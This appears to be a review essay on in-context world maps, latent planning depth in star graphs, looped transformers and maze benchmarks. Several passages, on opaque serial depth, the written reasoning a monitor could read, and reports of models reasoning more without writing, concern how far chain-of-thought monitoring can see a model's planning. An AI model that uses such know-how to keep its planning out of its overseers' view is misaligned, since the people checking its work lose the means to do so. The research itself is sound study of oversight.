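A map can arise as a by-product of copying and still contribute to the answer. Ransome's results suggest that it does, because erasing the map lowered the score by about 20 points, while erasing random directions did not lower it. This drop added to the drop from removing the top two copying heads, so those two heads can't account for all of the map's contribution. Ransome concludes that the map is part of how the copying heads work. The erased directions probably also carried other information about the words, so the 20 points are best read as an upper estimate of the map's own contribution.

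In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B alternating stretches of a grid walk and a ring walk over the same 16 words. With equal amounts of each, both layouts appeared in the model's activity at once, in perpendicular directions. The researchers would expect plain copying to produce a single blended layout. They also added the average difference between grid-walk and ring-walk activity to the activity on new ring prompts, which moved the predictions 45% of the way toward those for a grid. Adding a random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

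Kowalyshyn and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. Transplanting late-layer activity from a grid prompt into a ring prompt transferred almost all of the preference for grid moves, including moves that the ring prompt had never shown. But by the late layers, the transplanted activity already contained the answer from the grid run, which the model could have produced by copying from the grid walk it had read. Their version of the energy measure also rose slightly as the context grew, from 0.785 to 0.828, although a better fit should have lowered it. They conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure operate in parallel, which also fits Ransome's results.

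Testing a model on the next step of a walk can't show how much it relies on copying from the walk and how much on an internal map, because both methods give the same valid answers. Telling them apart requires a question whose answer never appears in the walk.

### Questions that copying cannot answer

Lepori and colleagues asked such questions in February 2026. They tested four open models: Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. They arranged the words on 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 grids or along lines of 16 and 25. Using probing methods like Park's, they confirmed that maps formed in these models, though in a few cases the map appeared early and later degraded.

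The models reliably named a valid next word when they only had to continue a walk in their own partly written reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message, even though only a few formatting marks separated it from their answer. The maps were equally good in both cases, so the researchers attribute the failure to how the models use the map. Longer walks did not fix it. Copying would explain the failure well. The last item before the answer is a formatting mark that never occurred in the walk, so an induction circuit has nothing to match.

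In their main test, adaptive world modeling, a model reads a walk and must then apply a rule such as "two cells down" to a new word. The prompt never states the layout and shows the rule only through example pairs, usually ten, but six for the two-step rule on the smaller grid. For words on a line, the prompt lists neighboring pairs instead of a walk. On the larger grid, one rule combined two cells down with one across.

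The open models did poorly throughout. Their best results on grids were about 40%, on the 4-by-4 grid, for both the one-step and the two-step rule. For the one-step rule, a model can reach a similar score by naming any neighbor of the word in question. The rule "one cell down" works for the twelve words in the top three rows. Two of these, the top corners, have two neighbors each. Six lie along an edge and have three, and the remaining four have four. A random neighbor is therefore correct with an average probability of

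(2 × 1/2 + 6 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/4) / 12 = 4/12 = 33.3%

The open models beat random guessing among neighbors, which gives 33.3%, by only about seven points. This shortcut fails for the two-step rule because the answer is never a neighbor, but guessing among the words not used in the examples also gives 33.3%.

To check whether the models had understood the map but failed to work out the rule, Lepori's group added every word's coordinates to the prompt and kept the examples. Some models then scored over 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. These models could infer the rule from examples and apply it when the layout was written out, so their difficulty was getting a usable layout from the walk.

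When the words reappeared in the examples, the network's representations of them also fitted the map less well than they had during the walk. This again fits the mixing account, since in an example the word before "city" is no longer its neighbor on the grid. The map seems to be tied to the stretch of text that produced it. Lepori's group also put solved tasks with the same words in the same places before the question, but the open models still performed poorly, and the group described the map as largely inert.

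Reasoning models did better, but only on simple layouts. The researchers gave GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash walks of 1,500 words, or 1,500 pairs for the lines, and let them reason before answering. Several did fairly well on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. A 1,500-word walk crosses each of the 24 links of the smaller grid about 60 times, which is enough for a short program to rebuild the layout. Taking two steps down a grid requires a consistent sense of direction in addition to the chain of neighbors that is sufficient for a line.

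Both Gemini models reached the top of the scale when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they too could apply the rule when given the layout. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but the grading didn't require them to place any words on it correctly. Telling the models the grid's size and that the rule depended on position raised their scores, but not to 100%.

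More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its accuracy, but turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised accuracy considerably, especially for predicting the next word on lines. Lepori's group speculate that faulty written reasoning interfered with a good internal map. They could not check this because they had no access to the models' internal activity. All four models are now more than a year old.

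### Demonstrations from other worlds

Matsutani and colleagues replied in September 2026 that models can use these maps if the prompt first shows them how. They put up to 32 worked demonstrations before the question. Each contains a walk, example pairs for the rule "two cells to the right", and a solved question, with the fruit words in new places every time. The model cannot copy an answer from a demonstration, because "lime" may be beside "fig" in one world and far from it in the next. Lepori's prompts had at most three solved tasks, which kept the words in the same places.

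The researchers also removed shortcuts within each walk. They left out lines, where two successive steps in the same direction give the answer directly. They dropped any question whose answer appeared exactly two words before or after the starting word, and made sure the answer appeared somewhere in the walk.

Demonstrations raised accuracy in all the models tested, on five layouts including a triangular grid and one whose edges wrap around. The gains leveled off as the number of demonstrations grew. They persisted when the demonstrations came from layouts of a different shape than the one in the question. Demonstrations without the walks, without the example pairs or with random answers helped much less.

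The probes suggest that better maps don't explain this result. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with 36 layers, on the 4-by-4 grid. The probe score is the chance that the probe ranks a random pair of neighbors as closer than a random pair of non-neighbors, so guessing would score 0.5. Overlap compares the two directions that the probe reads at different numbers of demonstrations, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical.

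| Layer | Probe score, no demonstrations | Probe score, 16 demonstrations | Overlap, 0 and 16 | Overlap, 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

The map was just as readable without demonstrations, but adding them moved it to a different subspace (a small set of directions in the network's activity) in the later layers. A probe trained on layer 36 without demonstrations scored only 0.66 on activity with 16 demonstrations. Adding more than 16 mostly left the map in place. The arrangement of the words relative to each other hardly changed.

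Matsutani's group propose that the later parts of the network can read the map from its new location. Two further measurements support this proposal. The words in the example pairs came to fit the map better as demonstrations were added, which Lepori's group had found missing. When the model answered, its middle and later layers also attended relatively more to the walk and less to the example pairs.

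They then erased the map and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell, compared with erasing random directions. Relative to random erasure, erasing the map did more damage with 16 demonstrations than with none in all 15 combinations of model and layout, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Much of this difference arose because random erasure did less damage with demonstrations in all 15 combinations. The absolute damage from erasing the map rose in only 8. For Qwen3-4B-Base on the 4-by-4 grid, erasing the map reduced the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.117 without demonstrations and 0.106 with 16, while random erasure reduced it by 0.221 and 0.052.

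These effects are small, since a reduction of 0.106 lowers the probability of the correct answer by about a tenth. The erasure was also incomplete. After twenty rounds, a newly trained probe at layer 20 still scored 0.68. The results are good evidence that demonstrations make the map matter more relative to the rest of the network's activity, but they don't show how much of the gain in accuracy comes from the map.

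Much of the gain in accuracy comes from elimination. On a 4-by-4 grid, as in Lepori's test, only three possible answers have not already appeared in the examples or the question. A model that learns from the examples only that answers never repeat earlier words can go from 6.25% accuracy to 33.3% without using a map.

Matsutani and colleagues tested this by shuffling the order of the walk in the question, which removes the information about neighbors but keeps the list of fruits. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well with a shuffled walk as with a real one. The researchers also measured how often each model chose one of the three remaining fruits, and how often that choice was correct. Both rates rose with demonstrations, and accuracy among the three exceeded the 33.3% expected by chance, though only modestly for the small Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers say that elimination explains a large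 part of the improvement, but not all of it.

The closed models provide the best evidence that models do more than eliminate options. GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus had to reply with one fruit and no explanation, with reasoning turned off or, for Gemini, set to low. GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations, far higher than elimination allows. Shuffling the walk clearly lowered these models' scores, so they were using the order of the words. Because they could write so little, they must have done most of the work inside the network.

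The finding that the map moves comes from small open models, which improved mostly by elimination. The models that clearly used the structure of the walk are closed, so nobody outside the companies that make them can probe them. It is plausible that the same change happens in the closed models, but no experiment has shown it.

Demonstrations from other worlds also helped in more practical tasks. In Othello, models made more legal moves after seeing other games. In the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, they got more cells right, a lenient measure the researchers chose because the models rarely solved a whole puzzle. On Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks on real websites, models chose the right next action more often after seeing solved tasks from other sites. The researchers did not probe for maps in these tasks, so the gains may come partly from learning what kind of answer is wanted.

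## How many steps ahead a model can plan without writing

In the fruit-grid tests, the answer was only two cells away. Routes are usually longer, and a model needs more than a map to choose between them. A complete map of the six rooms shows that Dax adjoins both Lorp and Wug, but not which is the right way to Zin. To choose Lorp, the model has to work back from the locked door to the key, and it could hold the whole map and still fail to follow such a chain within a forward pass. To measure how long a chain it can follow, researchers need a task in which the map is easy to read and only the search is hard.

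### The star-graph task

A star graph has a central node and several branches of equal length that meet only there. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, write k for the number of branches and m for the number of nodes on each. With three branches of three nodes, the graph has ten nodes. The prompt lists its edges in random order and uses random numbers as names, for example:

4 7, 5 3, 8 1, 2 8, 6 0, 5 9, 9 4, 3 6, 5 2

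Suppose a model is given node 5 as the source and node 7 as the target, and must reply with only the first node on the path between them. Node 5 has three neighbors (2, 3 and 9), which look alike because each has two edges and begins a branch of three nodes. A guess is therefore right one time in three. To do better, the model can trace back from the target. Node 7 is connected only to 4, the other edge at 4 leads to 9, and 9 is connected to 5, so the answer is 9. A solver could also follow all three branches outward at once until one reached 7, but it would have to keep track of three positions instead of one.

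Xu and colleagues count this as three steps, one for each edge between target and source. They leave out branches of two nodes, because the answer is then a direct neighbor of the target and an induction circuit can copy it from the edge list. They don't ask for the rest of the route because there is only one way to go on after 9, so it needs no planning.

Guessing is right half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten, so they rescale accuracy into a skill score:

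Skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. With three branches, an accuracy of 70% gives (0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.55. The same accuracy gives 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A score below 0 means the model does worse than guessing among the source's neighbors, for instance because it names nodes that aren't neighbors.

A model has "latent planning capacity" at a given depth if it beats guessing on graphs with at least one of five branch counts (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10). The margin must be so large that luck would produce it at most once in 100,000 tests. This standard requires strong evidence of planning, but a model can meet it with low accuracy, such as 26 correct answers out of 100 on graphs with ten branches.

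### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Bachmann and Nagarajan reported in 2024 that transformers trained with ordinary next-token prediction failed completely on star graphs when they had to write the whole route. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) notes that the first edge of such a route is harder to learn than the rest. During training, the network sees the correct route up to each point, so it can predict every node after the first by copying the next one along the branch. Bachmann and Nagarajan called this the Clever Hans cheat. Once the network has learned it, only predicting the first node still trains it to look ahead.

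In 2025, Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers that looked ahead at least 15 steps almost perfectly in a single forward pass. The two results seem to conflict, since both groups used small transformers.

Xu and colleagues trace the difference to the training problems. Saparov's group mixed shallow problems with deep ones. A network that can trace three steps back needs only to repeat the same operation to solve a four-step problem, so each depth prepares it for the next. If every training problem has five steps and only the final answer counts, a network that traces two steps back from the target stops in the middle of a branch and gets no credit for its partial progress. It has to discover the whole procedure at once. Finding a strategy and carrying it out are therefore separate abilities, and Saparov's result concerns only the second.

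To measure the first, Xu's group trained a fresh copy of each model on graphs of a single depth, with only the final answer as a guide. They started at three steps and added one step after each success. The models were a small transformer with no earlier training and general-purpose language models fine-tuned (trained further) on the graphs.

| Model | Training graphs per setting | Greatest depth learned | Branch counts solved at that depth |
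|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | 100,000 | 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 4 of 5 |

Skill was at least 0.96 when a model succeeded and close to zero when it failed. The small transformer's training shows why intermediate scores were rare. It first learned to guess among the source's neighbors. Then its accuracy on new graphs either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at the level of guessing while it memorized its training graphs. Adding attention heads, widening its layers, or increasing their number from 8 to 16 or 32 did not enable it to plan four steps ahead.

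Larger models gained more in breadth than in depth. With ten branches, the small transformer never even learned to name a neighbor of the source. Qwen2.5-7B, which is several thousand times larger, solved those graphs perfectly but could not solve deeper graphs than the small transformer could. Depth limited GPT-4o more than the total number of nodes did. It solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes (31 nodes in total) but not graphs with two branches of six nodes (13 in total).

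The last column of the table suggests that the ceiling depends partly on luck in training. Qwen3-8B learned to plan four steps with ten branches but not with two. At five steps, Qwen3-32B solved graphs with four or five branches but stayed at chance with two, three or ten. Two branches should be no harder than five, so some training runs probably happen to find the strategy while others don't. GPT-4o failed at six steps after training on only 100 graphs per setting, and Xu's group can't rule out that more data would help. They doubt it, because performance drops from perfect to chance when one step is added, and because the open models failed despite far more training graphs.

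### The seven steps of GPT-5.4

OpenAI doesn't let outsiders fine-tune GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, so Xu and colleagues only prompted it. They turned off its reasoning and gave it either zero or three solved examples, which used graphs of the same shape as the one in the question. The table shows the skill of models without fine-tuning, averaged over the five branch counts.

| Model | Solved examples | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
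|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

When given examples, GPT-5.4 was detectably better than chance at seven steps but not at eight, which is why the study's headline figure is seven. The model doesn't reliably solve seven-step graphs, since its skill has already fallen to 0.63 at six steps. The fine-tuned GPT-4o has a lower figure, five, but it plans those five steps almost without error.

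The strict threshold can also understate how far ahead a model can plan. Without examples, GPT-5.4 is credited with five steps because none of its scores at six steps met the threshold for any single branch count. But all five of those scores were positive. Together they amount to about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 138 expected from guessing, and luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

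Xu's group emphasize that the maximum number of steps a model could plan changed little between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, by one step when the prompt had no examples. Scores on shorter plans changed much more. At five steps without examples, the score rose from chance with GPT-4o to 0.46 with GPT-5.4.

They also treat seven as a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 could discover in training, which is debatable because nobody outside OpenAI knows which problems it trained on. If those problems included route-finding at many depths, GPT-5.4 had the same advantage as Saparov's networks. The figure of seven measures how far the model can carry out a strategy, regardless of how it learned the strategy.

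### Strategies that reach further than their training

The best evidence that the two abilities are separate comes from testing the fine-tuned models at depths they had not trained on. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, trained only on five-step graphs, stayed above chance up to eight steps, though their performance declined as the depth increased. (*The Depth Ceiling* puts GPT-4o's limit at four steps past its training depth in one passage, which would be nine steps.) Yet models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance.

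Writing out the path removes the limit, at least up to the 20 steps Xu and colleagues tested. They told the models to trace back from the target and trained them to write every node along the way. All four Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and scored at least 0.99 at 20 steps. The small transformer averaged 0.78 at that depth because it failed completely with ten branches and was perfect otherwise. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would see each step of such a plan.

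This comparison changes two things at once, since the models were both allowed to write and taught what to write. Another experiment partly separates the two effects. Xu's group taught the small transformer to write the trace, then removed the trace from the training answers one node at a time until only the final answer remained. With two branches, the network could plan six steps without writing, twice as many as it had learned to plan by itself. With three to five branches, it still planned no more than three steps. So teaching helps, but a network this small also needs the written steps.

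Changing what a network predicts can help it plan even without a written trace. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. The transformer solves nearly 100% of the paper's star graphs, including some with two nine-node branches, so a transformer can plan nine steps inside the network. The ceiling Xu's group found applies to ordinary next-token training on problems of one depth. Companies mostly train their language models on next tokens or written reasoning, but seldom on problems of only one depth.

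### Tracing back from the target

When the small transformer succeeds, its attention suggests that it works backward from the target. Xu and colleagues looked at the last token of the prompt, where the network produces its answer, and measured how much of its attention to the edge list went to edges on the path between source and target. With k branches, evenly spread attention would give that path a share of 1/k. In the four-step settings, all of which the network failed, the shares were 49%, 34%, 25%, 20% and 10% for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, almost exactly 1/k. Where the network succeeded with three or more branches, the share was well above 1/k. Early layers attended to the target and later layers to edges progressively closer to the source, which also fits working backward.

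The successful network showed no such pattern with two branches. Xu's group suggests that it may follow one branch outward and choose the other if the target isn't there.

Attention shows where a network takes information from, but not whether that information determines the answer. Xu's group did not switch off the relevant attention to see whether the answers changed. They also followed only the final token, although a network can combine edges at earlier positions too. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) provides some independent support. It reports the same backward tracing in networks trained to predict the next two tokens at once, both in a minimal network on tiny star graphs and in a standard eight-layer network on graphs with five branches.

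The large models' errors also suggest that they work backward from the target. On graphs deeper than those they trained on, these models often named a node on the correct branch but too far from the source, as if they had stopped early. Such nodes made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. That model had trained only on three-step graphs, so it may have learned to go back two nodes from the target, which gives the right answer at three steps but falls one node short at four. It was also the only fine-tuned language model that did no better than chance one step beyond its training depth. GPT-4o must have learned something closer to going back until it reached the source. After training on five-step graphs, it also solved graphs with three and four steps, so it can't have relied on a fixed count.

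### How far the result reaches

Most of the hints that help an agent choose a path in other environments are removed from star graphs by design. An agent looking for last year's invoices, for example, will open a folder called "archive" before one called "temp" without needing to look ahead. A model limited to five or seven steps on star graphs may therefore complete much longer plans elsewhere. An agent also gets new forward passes after every action, so it seldom has to work out a whole route in a single pass.

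In other respects star graphs are easy. There is only one way to go back from each node, and nothing changes along the way. In the six rooms, the model would have to track the key and the door as well as the route. Planning seven steps on a star graph therefore doesn't mean a model can plan seven actions in a computer system.

Tests in mathematics suggest that models' abilities without writing have grown quickly since GPT-5.4, the newest model Xu's group tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which measured how long people need for the competition problems that a model solves half the time without written reasoning. The result was 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Minutes also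 don't translate into planning steps, because a model may immediately recognize a trick that takes people fifteen minutes to find. Still, the increase between these consecutive models is more than eightfold. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, also reports that the company's models are becoming much smarter without verbalized reasoning, and he credits better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

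### Networks that run their layers more than once

A transformer's layers run in sequence, each on the output of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into a forward pass. Looped transformers raise this limit through recurrent depth, which means running the same layers several times before producing a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. It does as much sequential work as a 44-layer network and needs about as much computation, but stores only 22 layers' worth of weights. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192 in all.

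GPT-6 Astra apparently uses recurrent depth in moderation. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reports that OpenAI applied it to part of the model, and that its researchers said they limited its use to keep the model's written reasoning legible. Raschka considers this very likely but not officially confirmed. He quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying only that the depth of computation in Astra is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which would also be true of a model with more ordinary layers.

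*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers a way to compare such designs by their opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as written reasoning. Running all of a network's layers twice roughly doubles this depth. A design called COCONUT increases it much more by feeding the model's entire internal state back into its first layer instead of writing a token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) treats scaled-up versions of COCONUT as the standard example of high opaque depth. Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on what a network could compute, and a network may learn to use much less. The small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* gained no planning steps when its number of layers quadrupled.

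Looping a network's layers might still help, even though adding layers did not. Tracing back along a branch repeats one operation, and an ordinary network has to learn that operation separately in every layer that performs it. A looped network could learn it once and reuse it.

No 2026 study appears to have tested this on a map supplied in the prompt. The closest measurements concern facts stored in the models' weights. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch to answer questions that chain several stored facts, such as the birthplace of an author's mother. Ordinary transformers had trouble with chains longer than those in training. Looped transformers could handle longer chains if allowed more loops. For example, training on chains of up to five facts let them answer chains of ten. Too many loops made the answers worse, which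 researchers call overthinking, and this limited how long the chains could get.

*DiscoLoop* (2026) finds that plain looped transformers don't fully solve even questions that require combining two facts, because the first loop leaves its intermediate answer in a form that the next loop can't readily use. Converting that answer back into the network's ordinary representation of a word nearly closed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar combinations of facts. The study did not test longer chains.

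Some looped networks can repeat one operation for much longer. In *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026), the task is to advance a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change by a fixed rule at each step. In every training run, one looped design kept working to a depth of 60, beyond the depths it had trained on. It had trained on rollouts, which are sequences of the automaton's successive states, so the result shows more about carrying out a procedure than about discovering one.

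*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) comes closest to testing networks in an environment they meet only in the prompt. Each test prompt contains strings from an invented formal language, defined by a small automaton that the network has never seen. A network that ran two layers six times predicted the permitted next symbols better than one with twelve separate layers, but it was also twice as wide, which may explain some of its lead. To predict the next symbol, a network has to know the automaton's current state, but it doesn't have to choose a route to a distant state.

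## Finding routes through described graphs and mazes

Star graphs were designed to make a model find its route internally, without writing out its reasoning. Most route-finding tests let the model reason in writing before it answers. When the prompt also contains the complete map, a wrong answer usually means the model misread the map or searched it badly.

### Breadth-first search as a yardstick

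Here is a maze with nine rooms, drawn in text characters. Each # is a wall, each dot is a passage, and the traveler wants to get from A to I.

```
#######
#A.B.C#
#.###.#
#D#E#F#
#.#.###
#G.H.I#
#######
```

Breadth-first search lists every room one step from the start, then every new room two steps away, and so on. It also records which room it reached each one from.

| Steps from A | New rooms | Reached from |
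|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | (start) |
| 1 | B, D | A, A |
| 2 | C, G | B, D |
| 3 | F, H | C, G |
| 4 | E, I | H, H |

Reading the records back from I gives H, G, D and A, so the shortest route is A, D, G, H, I. The other way out of A leads to F, which is directly above I but separated from it by a wall. A traveler who only tried to get closer to I could easily end up at F.

The first route the search finds to any room is always a shortest one, because the search finishes all the rooms at one distance before it moves on to the next. It handles each room once and looks at each passage at most twice, so a computer can search a maze of 900 rooms in a fraction of a second. The search can also handle keys and locks if it lists states instead of rooms. The six rooms with the locked door have at most 16 states.

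A model can do all this in its chain of thought by writing out the table above. The work is easy but tedious, and because every line depends on earlier lines, adding a single passage that is not in the maze can make the result wrong.

### CogEval and MANGO

Psychologists had tested planning in people with videos and sequences of pictures. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, rewrote such experiments as text that was unlikely to be in the models' training data. In the simplest one, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds 50 dollars. The model has to say which room to enter from the lobby.

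Other prompts described the graphs as rooms in no particular order, as people with social ties, or as related objects. In most conditions, something then changed and the model had to answer again. The scores below are GPT-4's averages across graphs and types of description, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Change in the example | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reward | The chest in room 5 now holds 100 dollars | 0.67 |
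| Changed connections | Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5 | 0.60 |
| Shortcut | A new door leads from the lobby through room 7 to room 6 | 0.56 |
| Detour | The usual door to room 6 is blocked, but rooms 7 and 8 lead there | 0.55 |

These are poor scores for questions with two or three possible answers. The shortcut question is flawed, though, because it asks only for the most money, and room 2 still leads to the 50 dollars, so a model can ignore the new door and still answer correctly. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on this condition to 1.00 but did not help in a version with a teleporter.

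GPT-4 scored 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. The shape of the graph mattered more than the choice of model. The models did worst on graphs with dense clusters of nodes and few links between the clusters, where they invented edges, went in loops, or took long routes to an adjacent node. Asked for the shortest path into a neighboring cluster, GPT-4 failed in all 30 runs at its least random setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at other settings. Explaining breadth-first search in the prompt helped with routes inside a cluster but barely helped with routes to a neighboring one.

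Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models did not understand cognitive maps, which are representations of how the parts of an environment connect. Yet the same models did well when asked to list which rooms were connected. They had trouble chaining those connections into a route.

*MANGO* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses maps from 53 text adventure games. The model reads a walkthrough of a game, then answers questions about where a given series of moves ends and how to get from one place to another. A question counts as hard if the answer uses a step that isn't in the walkthrough. In Zork I, for instance, the walkthrough goes from the Dome Room down to the Altar, and the model has to work out the way back by reversing each move.

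GPT-4 scored 0.83 on easy destination questions and 0.58 on hard ones. On route questions, it scored 0.55 and 0.45. People answered a sample of the questions perfectly. Wrong place names earned partial credit if they shared letters with the right one, which somewhat inflated the gap between destinations and routes. Still, finding a route requires search, unlike following stated moves. GPT-3.5 could often follow moves but found only 3% of the hard routes.

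### Writing out the dead ends too

On star graphs, models that learned to write out the path backward from the target handled 20 steps without difficulty. An ordinary maze is harder because the path back from the goal also forks, and a trace of the correct route doesn't show how to choose at a fork.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, trained a language model on 50,000 grids of up to 10 by 10 squares and tested it on grids of up to 20 by 20. Each grid had exactly one valid path. They compared three kinds of training answer:

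| What the model learned to write | Optimal plans |
|---|---|
| Only the moves | 19.0% |
| A trace of the correct path, then the moves | 26.5% |
| The possible moves from each square explored, then the path and the moves | 76.5% |

The last format, called a cognitive map, is close to breadth-first search written out in words. It worked better when the model explored from the goal (76.5%) than from the start (61.8%). With it, the model learned a procedure that carried over to larger grids, whereas the trace of the correct path left out the part of the work that grows with grid size.

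Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model, did not produce such maps even when the prompt included worked examples. Later models don't need the training. In a 2026 maze study, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote out breadth-first searches without being told to.

### Edge lists, coordinates and drawings

A prompt can present the nine-room maze in at least three ways: as the drawing, as a list of edges (A–B, B–C, C–F, A–D, D–G, G–H, H–E, H–I), or as a list of the drawing's 17 open squares by row and column. With rows and columns numbered from zero, the list of squares begins (1,1), (1,2), (1,3). Breadth-first search gives the same route from all three, but a language model has to do different work for each.

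To find the neighbors of H in the edge list, the model looks for pairs that contain H, a matching task that transformers do well. With coordinates, H is (5,3), so the model has to compute that the square above is (4,3) and check whether it is on the list. The model receives the drawing as one long string of text, so it has to work out by counting which squares touch, while a person can see this directly. The square below any given square comes eight characters later, counting the line break, and in a drawing 30 characters wide it comes 31 characters later.

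Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, measured the difference on 50 mazes of each size from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9. They also released the tests as a public platform, *SpatialBench*. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved when the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step first.

| Model | Edge list, 5×5 | Drawing, 5×5 | Edge list, 9×9 | Drawing, 9×9 |
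|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 34 | 42 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 26 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 8 | 12 |

Three of the four models did far better with edge lists. GPT-5-mini did about equally badly with both formats, and it is unclear why. Without the instruction to reason, Gemini's score on 5-by-5 edge lists dropped from 86% to 8%, and Claude's from 78% to zero.

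The scoring was harsh because an answer had to match one reference path exactly, although these mazes contain loops and can have several good routes. This rule can't explain the gap between formats, since it applied to both. But something else about the drawings may have lowered scores. With no instruction to reason, Gemini solved 34, 34, 16, 14 and 10% of the drawn mazes as maze size increased, and GPT-5-mini solved 32, 32, 16, 16 and 10%. Such close agreement between unrelated models is odd and may indicate a problem in the test itself.

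Li and colleagues also asked four questions about distances in each maze, the last identical to the first. Gemini usually repeated its whole search, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often referred back to its earlier analysis. Li and colleagues count Gemini's repetition as evidence that models don't build up spatial knowledge. This evidence is weak, because the map was still in the prompt and repeating an exact search is a reliable way to answer.

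Older chat models show a similar ranking of formats. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B mazes of 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 rooms. On average, the models solved 34% of the mazes from coordinates, 27% from a description in sentences, 15% from a drawing made of text characters and 7% from an image. The differences were clearest for DeepSeek-V3, which solved 70% from coordinates and 5% from images.

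### Misreading the map and searching it badly

Jiang and colleagues then kept the coordinate format and asked separate questions about the same text. One was pure reading: list the open squares in a given row. The models got 92% to 100% of these right at every size up to 30 by 30, so the length of the prompt was not the problem. The other questions required a little more. These are the percentages of correct answers on 10-by-10 mazes, where guessing gives 25% in the first two columns:

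| Model | Which directions are open from this square? | Which branch leads to the goal? | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34 | 62 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36 | 33 | 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38 | 50 | 0 |

Jiang's group conclude that the models have the separate abilities but fail to combine them over a long route. The first column makes this hard to accept in full, because a model that can name the open directions only slightly more often than chance does not have a usable map, however well it copies out rows. Before a model can search the map, it must work out from the text which squares connect. An edge list states those connections directly.

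The routes contained both kinds of error. Jumps between squares that don't touch rose from 8% of moves on the smallest mazes to 38% on 20-by-20 ones. Models that entered a dead end backed out at most 2% of the time. They also chose correctly less often at junctions along a route than when asked about a junction separately. On 10-by-10 mazes, they were right 30% of the time along a route and 48% when asked separately. On 30-by-30 mazes, the figures were 12% and 40%. Jiang's group attributed this gap to the difficulty of keeping a long plan together. Part of it may arise simply because the right choice after a wrong turn is often to go back, which these models almost never did.

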